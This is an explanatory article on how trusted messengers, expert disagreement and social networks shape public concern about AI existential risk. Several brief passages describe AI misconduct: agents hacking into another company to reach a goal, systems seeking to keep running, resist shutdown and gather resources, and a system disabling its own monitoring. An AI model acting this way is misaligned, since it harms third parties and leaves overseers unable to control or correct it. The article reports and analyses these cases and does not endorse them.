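# Trusted messengers and public concern about AI risk, including the role of Elon Musk

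## What is a credible messenger, and what counts as public concern?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI developers have argued about it for decades, and the mainstream news now covers it. Few people who hear claims about this risk can check them, so most judge whoever makes them instead. A credible messenger is someone an audience believes is informed and honest about the subject.

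### The claim, and why a layperson cannot check it

The usual version of the claim concerns loss of control. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals, and people hand these systems more and more work to do on their own. A system's actual goals may differ from the ones its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gains resources, so it tends to pursue both, a tendency specialists call instrumental convergence. If the system is also far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

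Laypeople cannot check forecasts of AI catastrophe by observation, because the systems in question do not exist yet. Present-day incidents provide some evidence. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into another company to solve a problem, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Readers could see this as a system overrunning its limits to reach a goal or as poor security at one firm. Judging which reading is better takes technical knowledge, and even specialists disagree. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from Scripps News, quoted Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that a scientific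 claim has to be open to disproof. Her objection applies most strongly to the forecast as a whole, since researchers with a laboratory can test single steps of the argument, such as whether a current system resists shutdown.

A layperson learns little about the size of AI risk by deferring to experts, because their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at 99.9%. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, so a difference in training hardly explains the gap between their estimates. Estimates vary partly because some people on such lists count only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment.

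Surveys of ordinary researchers give a steadier measure of concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts, which runs this series of surveys, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

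Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and its authors think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to a different complaint, about the wording of the questions. In 2023 it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways and got similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. Those results don't show whether the people who replied think like the people who did not. Estimates can differ greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a close variant of the question, asked before the event began, among a Harvard University audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

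In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief: that AI is a tool people can always switch off, and that it is an agent that will develop drives of its own. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Most participants barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", and those who knew it least tended to worry least. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlations are weak, and worry could instead lead people to seek out the literature. He also gave each participant a short text to read, usually a warning about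 advanced technology. Their views hardly changed, so a short argument is unlikely to settle the matter for people without their training.

Some experts think that extinction is the wrong thing to ask about. RAI UK, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that researchers who described their worries in their own words mostly named more immediate and more social problems. Critics quoted by Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, argue that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A "catastrophic" risk also need not involve extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set the bar for a catastrophe at, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance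 of catastrophe within five years.

Asking chatbots to estimate the risk adds little, because they learned from human writing and their answers are hardly independent of human opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the researchers' question to 241 language models, and the figure in its title matches the researchers' latest median. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times Australia.

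### Where the term "credible messenger" comes from

People who work in violence prevention and youth justice use "credible messenger" more narrowly, for someone who shares a past with the audience. In *Credible Messenger And Lived Experience Mentoring Programs*, DuBois describes mentors who work with young people on probation and have often been through the courts themselves. A well-known version began in Chicago in 2000. Gary Slutkin, an epidemiologist, thought that gun violence spreads like an infection and that outreach workers should go to the people most likely to pass it on. He told ProPublica he wanted workers who "have credibility and access to the population that you need to talk to", which in Chicago meant men with criminal records. These workers may talk someone out of a revenge shooting, or find a relative or a pastor who can.

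Credible messenger programmes are based on the idea that people who distrust institutions may still listen to someone who grew up on the same streets. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Maguire, Telep and colleagues (2024) note in *PROTOCOL*, the plan for a systematic review of these programmes, that some evaluations found less violence, others found no effect and a few found an increase. They knew of no randomised trials. DuBois sees potential for reducing reoffending, but he found too little research to say whether mentors who share their clients' past do better than other mentors. There is less evidence that credible messengers change what people do than that they get people to listen.

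A former gang member is both informed and trusted on street violence because he has lived through it. AI existential risk has no equivalent messenger, because nobody has lived through an AI system escaping human control. The people who know most about the technology are often strangers to the audience, and many of them work for the companies that build it. In an interview described by SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

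### Fame, expertise and trust

Source credibility is how expert and honest an audience judges a speaker to be. It depends on the audience as much as on the speaker, so the same person can be credible to one audience and not to another. It is distinct from fame, which only determines how many people hear the message.

The American singer Sheryl Crow was among those who reacted with alarm to the warnings of September 2026. She can reach an enormous audience, and many of her listeners may think her sincere, but she has no special knowledge of AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off those warnings, had worked on training AI models at two leading laboratories. He had expertise, but hardly anyone outside the field knew his name before he resigned. A retired teacher who has lived on the same street for thirty years might know only what she reads in the paper about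 AI and reach only her neighbors, but a dozen households would take her word on most things.

None of the three is a complete messenger for the general public. Crow can make people notice the subject, Coxon can give them a reason to take it seriously, and the teacher can tell her neighbours that she finds the reason convincing. She can also pass on a mistake just as effectively, because her neighbours may trust her even when she is wrong.

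A person's trust network is the people and institutions through which they hear claims and decide which to accept. Suppose a bus driver named Dana has a network made up of her sister, two colleagues, her union, her church, a local television station and a teacher who lives down the road. If the teacher follows the news about AI and passes on a view of it, she is an opinion leader. Opinion leaders follow a subject and tell people in their own circle what to make of it, and most are not famous.

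Dana can also be influenced by prominent people she doesn't know personally. If a senator she votes for calls AI a threat and she adopts the view without looking into it, she has followed an elite cue, a position taken by a prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to their own opinion. If Dana's brother decides the threat is hype because he dislikes the senator, that is backlash, a move away from a claim because of who makes it. Elon Musk could plausibly produce both reactions with the same statement, because some audiences admire him and others cannot stand him.

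Hearing from one person may also not be enough to change someone's mind. Dana might dismiss the risk when her sister mentions it, and start to worry only after a colleague and the teacher are worried too. Sociologists call this complex contagion, in which people adopt a belief or behaviour only after several of their contacts have. People can pick up plain news, by contrast, from a single contact.

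### Five things that "concern" can mean

A headline about public concern may refer to any of several outcomes, and a messenger can change one of them without touching the rest.

- **Having heard of the risk.** A man sees Coxon's resignation on the evening news and remembers that a researcher quit over AI.
- **Believing it real.** A woman tells a pollster that AI is likely to destroy humanity, as 53% of Americans did in an October 2025 poll cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
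- **Worrying about it.** A father thinks the chance is small, perhaps one in fifty, and lies awake over it because he has children.
- **Ranking it above other issues.** A voter who has to name the country's most important problem says AI, ahead of prices or health care.
- **Acting or voting on it.** A student telephones her representative about an AI bill, or votes against a candidate who opposes it.

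Public concern, in the strict sense, is the worry people report in surveys. It differs from salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among other issues.

A person can be high on one of these outcomes and low on another. The father worries more than many people who think the danger is far likelier, and someone can believe in extinction by AI but feel little about it because it seems centuries away. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, similarly distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it, and notes that neither translates directly into what they do. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, in which the vast majority of the public opinion questions measure what people think, so there is much more evidence on awareness and belief than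 on feeling or action.

Public concern about AI can mean how worried people are about it or how much priority they give it over other issues. Suppose a pollster asks Dana how worried she is that AI could end humanity, and she says "very worried". The pollster then asks her to rank twelve issues by their importance to her vote. She puts the cost of groceries first, then her health insurance, then the schools, and AI comes ninth. Both answers are truthful, because she can be very worried about many issues but can rank only one first. If 600 of 1,000 respondents answered as Dana did, and the other 400 were not worried and also ranked something else first, the pollster could accurately report that 60% of the public is very worried about extinction by AI and that nobody considers it the top issue. A politician who read only the first finding would badly overestimate how much AI will affect votes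 in the next election.

Action is even harder to infer from a poll. The blog SmarterArticles questions what effect belief in AI risk has on a person who reads a warning about extinction and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to summarise a document. But one person giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, so someone who sincerely fears it has little reason to stop using them. Calls to legislators, donations, protest attendance and votes are better measures of action, because each is at least an attempt to change what companies and governments do.

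## Why do people judge a risk by who reports it?

People take most of what they believe from others. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could investigate any one of them, but not all of them. Most people's beliefs about AI existential risk also rest on what others have told them.

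### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig describes reliance on an expert as a case in which a person, B, has good reasons to believe that the expert, A, has good reasons to believe something. B might know that A has studied the subject for years and has no motive to lie, but be unable to follow A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each of them could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

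Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number, and none of them could have done the experiment alone. Physicists who believed only what they had checked themselves therefore could not accept most of modern physics.

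Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can ignore motives and test the argument. So the public can reasonably ask who pays an AI researcher, even though the answer would not settle a technical dispute.

His account helps less when experts disagree. He thinks a rational layperson must then either suspend belief or form a belief on an admittedly nonrational basis. Experts disagree about existential risk from AI, and a voter may still have to choose between candidates who want to regulate AI and candidates who do not.

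### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a novice can often do better than suspend belief. He lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert over another: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because the arguments rest on claims that only specialists can assess. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted, a novice has some reason to think that expert knows more. A viewer of a debate about AI may not know whether a claim about training methods is true, but can notice that nobody answered it. However, practised debaters look well informed even when they are not.

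Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but are not much use in settling the main dispute over AI, which divides even Turing Award winners.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because every expert a novice consults may have it. Researchers in any field who compete for money have some reason to exaggerate the importance of their results. Both sides of the AI debate have a similar incentive, since engineers at AI companies depend on sales of AI, and charities that work to prevent AI catastrophe depend on donors who fear one.

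Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep turning out right, novices who check them can infer that the person is an expert without becoming experts themselves. Novices can't check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful, so they can only check smaller predictions, such as when AI systems will reach some level of ability. A good record on those is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but someone could predict the technology well and still be wrong about its consequences.

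### What a trusted name adds to the same words

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) measured how people respond to the same text when it is credited to different sources. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles, on antihistamine sales, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had one version arguing for a claim and another arguing against it, and ended with the name of either a trusted or a distrusted source. The article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy.

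The students gave their opinions five days before reading the booklet, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. To keep them from connecting the stages, the researchers presented the first questionnaire as a national opinion survey and handed out the booklets during a guest lecture. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions and their 244 readings of articles, half of them with a trusted name at the end.

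Distrust of the source made students less likely to accept an article's position, but they learned about as much from it. Immediately after reading, students had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when they trusted the source and 6.6% when they distrusted it. ("Net" means the cases that moved towards the position minus those that moved away.) They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly with a trusted source and 81.5% with a distrusted one.

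The size of the effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda*'s produced none. On cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted produced a slightly larger change than *Fortune* magazine, 16.7% compared with 12.9%, though with about 30 readings in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance.

Four weeks later the trusted sources' advantage had gone. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect. More than half of the students could still name who had written the articles. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students remembered the arguments but had stopped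 connecting them with their sources.

This experiment is weaker evidence for a real rise than it appears from the figures, because Hovland and Weiss tested whether the two groups changed differently and had no comparison group that read nothing. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, call it a relative sleeper effect when persuasion by a distrusted source fades less than persuasion by a trusted one. An absolute sleeper effect requires a rise in persuasion that does not also occur among people who never saw the message. Some earlier reviewers had found the sleeper effect so unreliable that they advised researchers to give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available studies and found that persuasion did grow over time when the arguments and the reason for distrust both had a strong effect at first, the audience was able and motivated to think about the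 message, and people learned of the reason for distrust after the message.

The last condition matters for public warnings about AI because readers usually see the speaker's name first, in the headline. Those who distrust the speaker may then discount the argument as they read it, or skip it. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with an issue that one brings the other to mind. A distrusted person who becomes famous for warning about AI could therefore keep putting people off long after they have forgotten any particular speech.

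### How much a warning should move a listener

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a warning ought to change someone's mind. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warns if the risk is real) / P(warns if it is not)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the messenger is to give the warning if the danger exists than if it does not.

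Suppose Dana, the bus driver, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses an existential risk, and then a retired researcher with nothing to gain warns her about it. She believes such a person would have an 80% chance of warning her if the risk were real and a 20% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises her odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 1,000 technologies each looked as risky to Dana as AI does, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. The researcher would warn about 40 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the harmless ones, so 40 of his 230 warnings, or about 17%, would be correct.

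Now suppose the warning comes from a consultant who sells safety audits to companies that use AI. She would be just as likely to warn about a real danger, but she would also warn 60% of the time if there were none, so Dana's estimate should rise only to about 7%. An engineer who will lose his job and his shares by speaking might warn only 40% of the time even if the danger were real, but he would almost never warn if there were none. If Dana puts the chance of a false warning from him at 2%, his warning raises her estimate to about 51%.

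| Messenger | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Dana's estimate after a warning | Dana's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired researcher with no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 1% |
| Consultant who gains by warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7% | 3% |
| Engineer who loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 51% | 3% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The engineer misses more real dangers than the other two, but his warning is the strongest evidence of danger because he rarely gives a false one. His silence is weak evidence of safety, since he would often stay silent about a real danger. If he says nothing, Dana should lower her estimate from 5% to about 3%, whereas silence from the retired researcher should lower it to about 1%. Similarly, the fact that most employees of AI companies have not resigned in protest is only weak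 evidence that AI is safe, because they have a lot to lose.

The engineer's result depends heavily on the 2%. If Dana thought there was a 10% chance that he would give a false warning, perhaps because he wanted attention or had quarrelled with his manager, the ratio would drop to 4 and his warning would be worth no more than the retired researcher's. It is therefore worth checking whether a warning actually hurts the speaker's interests. This is especially hard to judge for heads of AI companies, because a warning may invite regulation but also advertise how powerful their products are.

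A listener's starting estimate also matters. Someone who begins at one in a thousand and gives the engineer's warning the same ratio of 20 ends at about 2%, while Dana ends at 51%. Both have responded correctly, so people who give a trusted messenger's warning the same weight can still disagree widely about the risk.

People seem to give extra weight to a speaker who argues against expectation. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), participants read a speech that took a strong environmental position in a dispute over a company's pollution. The speech persuaded people more when they had reason to expect the opposite from the speaker, for example because he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience. Participants took the surprise as a sign that the facts had compelled him to take that position.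 This matches the direction of the Bayesian result, but the study doesn't show that people adjust by the right amount. A speaker can also surprise an audience without losing anything.

### When a second signature adds almost nothing

Warnings about AI often come as open letters with long lists of names. The agreement of other experts is on Goldman's list of evidence, but he shows that its value depends on how they came to agree. When two people sign, the likelihood ratio becomes:

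P(first signs if real) × P(second signs if real, given that the first did) / [P(first signs if not real) × P(second signs if not real, given that the first did)]

If the second signatory copies the first whether or not the claim is true, the two terms for the second signatory are equal and cancel, leaving only the first signatory's ratio. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The terms also cancel for a follower who copies the guru only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to copy when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

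The retired researcher's warning raised Dana's estimate from 5% to 17%. If a friend of his signs 90% of his warnings, whether true or false, her signature should leave the estimate at 17%, and so should the signatures of a hundred friends like her. If the friend is slightly discerning, and signs 90% of his correct warnings and 80% of his false ones, Dana's estimate should rise to 19%. A second researcher who is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently would instead raise it from 17% to 46%.

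Signatories' agreement can count as evidence even if they have discussed their reasons with each other. Goldman says that a second expert also adds evidence by checking the first one's reasons and finding no flaws that hold up. The value of the second signature depends on whether that expert would have declined to sign if the first had been wrong. A smaller group of people who think for themselves can therefore be stronger evidence than a larger group who repeat their leader.

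Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement is clearly informative in at least one kind of case. If the friend chose to follow the retired researcher because she had checked his record and found it better than his rivals', Dana can infer from her signature that he is probably reliable, which Dana may not have known. The algebra still holds, but the friend no longer meets its condition, because she is more likely to be following someone who is right. Agreement from followers who chose carefully whom to follow is therefore some evidence, though still less than agreement from the same number of independent experts.

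Most signatories of an open letter on AI probably formed their views partly on their own and partly under the influence of others. They may have read the same books and worked in the same laboratories, and some may have signed because a colleague asked. Their signatures are therefore stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but weaker than the same number of independent opinions. The same is true of a long list of people who dismiss the danger, because sceptics of AI risk also read and repeat one another.

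### Why the same messenger persuades some people and not others

Dana can apply Bayes' theorem to her 0.8 and 0.2, but she has to get those numbers from somewhere else. In practice people rely on a general sense of whom they trust, and they rely on it most when they know little about the subject. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities that manage it. When people felt they knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities judged its risks lower and its benefits higher. Trust had no significant relationship with either judgement when people felt knowledgeable. The study is correlational, so some participants may have trusted the authorities because they already thought the technology was safe.

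Most people know little about AI existential risk, so trust should matter a great deal. Whether it raises or lowers concern depends on whom people trust. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who trusted those in control of a hazard worried less about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a similar result for AI, that people who trusted scientists to develop it responsibly viewed it more favourably. A campaign that raised trust in AI researchers could therefore make the public less worried, unless the researchers people trusted were the ones giving warnings.

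Trust may also be easier to lose than to gain. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked people how good and bad news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. They said bad news would lower their trust much more than good news would raise it. Slovic suggests several reasons: bad events are more visible, people find sources of bad news more believable, and someone who already distrusts an organisation avoids the contact that might change their mind. Part of the difference may come from the events themselves, since an accident is a more definite event than a year without one. Still, a messenger who warns about AI faces the same problem, because one confident prediction that fails in public might lose them more trust than several correct ones gained.

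Shared values affect trust even when the expert's qualifications stay constant. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans the credentials of fictional scientists and a passage in which each scientist described a risk as high or low. On climate change, people with egalitarian and communal values were more likely to accept the scientist as an expert when he called the risk high, while people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more likely to do so when he called it low. The researchers found similar patterns on nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns. They call this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about facts that fit the values of one's group.

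Deciding whether a scientist is an expert only after hearing the conclusion is worse than ordinary distrust, because someone who does this can never learn anything unwelcome from scientists. In Bayesian terms, the listener picks the likelihood ratio to fit the answer they want. A listener who decides beforehand whom to trust, partly by shared values, is in a better position, because people who want the same things have less reason to deceive one another.

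An earlier study suggests that shared values can also make people more receptive to unwelcome arguments. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) attributed arguments about the vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus, to fictional experts whose appearance and publications hinted at their values. Groups with different values disagreed more when each expert took the side expected of someone with those values. They disagreed less when the experts took unexpected sides, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to be like them. If the same holds for AI, a conservative audience would take a warning more seriously from a conservative engineer than from an equally qualified progressive one.

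Disliking a speaker does not by itself justify backlash. Suppose Dana's brother thinks a senator's warnings about AI are worthless because she would issue them whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and he should stay at 5%. He should go below 5% only if he thinks she is more likely to warn when there is no danger. If he put the probability of a warning at 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.5 when it isn't, her warning should take him down to about 3%. Few politicians are wrong that reliably, so a person who grows less worried about AI because a disliked politician is worried has probably made a mistake.

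### Is it rational to defer at all?

Laypeople can find it hard to assess arguments on their merits and ignore who makes them, as some people say they should. In an online discussion of a proposal to shut down AI development, one self-described layperson said that every argument for the danger had convinced some people who knew more about AI and failed to convince others. The commenter saw no reason to trust their own judgement over that of the unconvinced experts, and suspected that the arguments had flaws only an expert could see. The commenter wanted an explanation of why the experts disagreed. Another participant replied that laypeople can often recognise a silly argument even from someone who knows far more than they do.

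A layperson can reject the worst arguments on each side of the AI risk debate, such as the claim that AI cannot be dangerous because it would have to obey the law. The better arguments depend on how future systems will behave, and on that question a layperson's judgment adds little to what experts have already considered.

The commenter's position also doesn't imply that the risk is negligible. Suppose two equally reliable researchers form their views independently, and one tells Dana the risk is real while the other tells her it isn't. The first report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second has a ratio of 1/4, so they cancel and her estimate stays at 5%. People who suspend judgement between experts keep whatever estimate they had before, and a 5% chance of human extinction would be an enormous risk. Many people instead ignore the question because experts disagree, which amounts to siding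 with the experts who see no danger.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* gives a stronger reason to doubt experts. It cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This objection applies fully to AI existential risk, which is very uncertain. If experts did no better than chance on it, their forecasts would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. But novices would do no better, so the objection gives them no reason to prefer their own forecasts. It is also weaker against reports of fact. An engineer who says that a system disabled its own monitoring last week is reporting something he saw, which requires honesty and competence more than foresight.

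Hardwig argues that a person who always thought for themselves would end up with crude, untested and therefore less rational beliefs. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, goes further and defends belief on authority even for people who value their autonomy. A patient who refuses all medical advice can still be wrong, and probably will be more often than one who listens to a competent doctor. The same reasoning supports some deference on AI, but less than in medicine, because medicine has a long record of cures that outsiders can check.

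Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that accepting what authorities say is presumptively rational but tends to close off debate. He doesn't think the solution is for citizens to master every complex field. Hardwig would let laypeople raise objections but leave experts to judge the merit of those objections. That could end a discussion quickly in a field where the experts agree. AI experts disagree, so a citizen who gets an unconvincing answer from one researcher can take the same question to another who has a strong incentive to find fault with that answer.

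## How does a warning spread from a public figure to ordinary people?

Few people hear a public figure's warning in full. Suppose a well-known physicist tells an interviewer that AI could end humanity. A local television station spends forty seconds on the interview in its evening news. A teacher sees the report, reads two articles and mentions the warning at the weekend to her neighbor Dana, the bus driver. Dana discusses it with a colleague. Over the next few weeks, she either starts to believe it or forgets it.

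The warning can stop at any of these steps. The station may choose another story, or the teacher may not be watching. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news. The teacher may also decide the subject is too gloomy for a weekend. If the warning had an even chance of getting through each of four steps (the station's choice, the teacher's viewing, the conversation and Dana's own judgement), it would change her mind about one time in sixteen.

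### Opinion leaders and the two-step flow

The best-known account of how ideas spread through personal contact is the two-step flow model, which the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld set out in *Personal Influence* (1955). In this model, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who pay less attention to the media. Lazarsfeld had first suggested this after studying voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. He and Katz then used interviews that asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whom they listened to on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every social level, and a woman whose friends asked her about films was not especially likely to be the one they asked about politics.

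The two-step flow hypothesis predicts that a broadcast warning will first affect people who follow the subject and reach everyone else later, through talk. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the follow-up studies and concluded that they largely supported the hypothesis but also refined it considerably.

The two-step model did not explain well how major news spreads. *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (Deutschmann and Danielson, 1960) found that most people learned of major events directly from the media. Other researchers found that people often discuss the news with equals, and that an idea may pass through more than two steps. The model's defenders came to apply it more to influence than to information. Under that interpretation, someone could learn from television that a physicist is worried about AI and still wait for a teacher's opinion before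 worrying too.

It is also unclear how much individual opinion leaders matter. Centola (2020), in *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery*, describes the opinion leaders of the original model as well-connected people who filter broadcasts for most of the public. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the importance of such people in computer simulations. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades depended mainly on a critical mass of easily influenced people rather than on unusually influential ones. Watts and Dodds say their results don't rule out an important role for influentials.

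People seem to be turning towards those they know. DiResta reports on the 2026 Trust Barometer, a survey of about 33,000 people in 28 countries by the public relations firm Edelman. Nearly all respondents said recent events had affected whom they trust. Among them, trust in neighbours, family and friends rose by a net 11 points, as did trust in co-workers. Trust in national government leaders fell by a net 16 points and trust in major news organisations by a net 11. Respondents were describing their own changes in trust, and they may behave differently. If their reports are roughly right, the second step of the two-step flow matters more than it used to.

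### Which warnings people accept

A message can reach people without changing their opinions. The political scientist John Zaller explains why in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), using a model called receive-accept-sample. People receive a message if they follow politics closely enough to come across it and understand it. They accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their political leanings, and they usually notice because of an elite cue, such as the speaker's party. When a pollster calls, they sample from the ideas they have accepted, answering with whichever come to mind first, so the same person can give different answers months apart without having thought about the subject in between.

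The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it after receiving it. The table uses invented figures to illustrate a case in which a Democratic senator warns about AI and no prominent Republican agrees with her.

| How closely the person follows politics | Receives the warning | Democrat accepts it | Democrat changes | Republican accepts it | Republican changes |
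|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Closely | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

Among Republicans, those who follow politics somewhat are the most likely to change their minds, because those who barely follow it don't hear the senator and those who follow it closely know to reject her warning. The two parties therefore differ most among the people who know the most about politics. If leading Republicans gave the same warning, concern would rise with attention to politics in both parties. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Early on, when leaders mostly agreed, support for the war was highest among the best informed. Later, when leaders had split, well-informed liberals and conservatives split too.

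The model does not easily explain cases in which public opinion changed without leaders urging the change. Berinsky (2007), in *Assuming the Costs of War*, examined opinion on the Iraq War at a time when Democratic leaders offered voters little clear opposition to follow. Well-informed Democrats turned against the war anyway. Berinsky argues that they were reacting against President Bush's position, so a single prominent figure can divide the public even without a prominent opponent. Zaller himself wrote about another difficult case, in which President Clinton's approval rose by about ten points in the first days of the Lewinsky scandal despite heavily negative coverage. He attributed the rise to peace and a good economy.

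The model predicts that public opinion on AI risk will be very unstable while the parties have no settled positions. People who can't tell whether a warning suits their side will tend to accept it, and will accept the next reassurance as well, so their answers to pollsters will depend on which they heard last. Experiments that test cues from celebrities and party figures measure their effects more directly.

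### How a warning changes on the way

In Zaller's model people either take in a message or don't, but people who pass a message on also change it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor and ignores others that experts consider serious. Borrowing from communications theory, they describe a signal that passes through stations, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The stations include scientists, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and circles of friends and colleagues. People's responses then have effects, such as new regulation or lost sales, that can set off another round of alarm.

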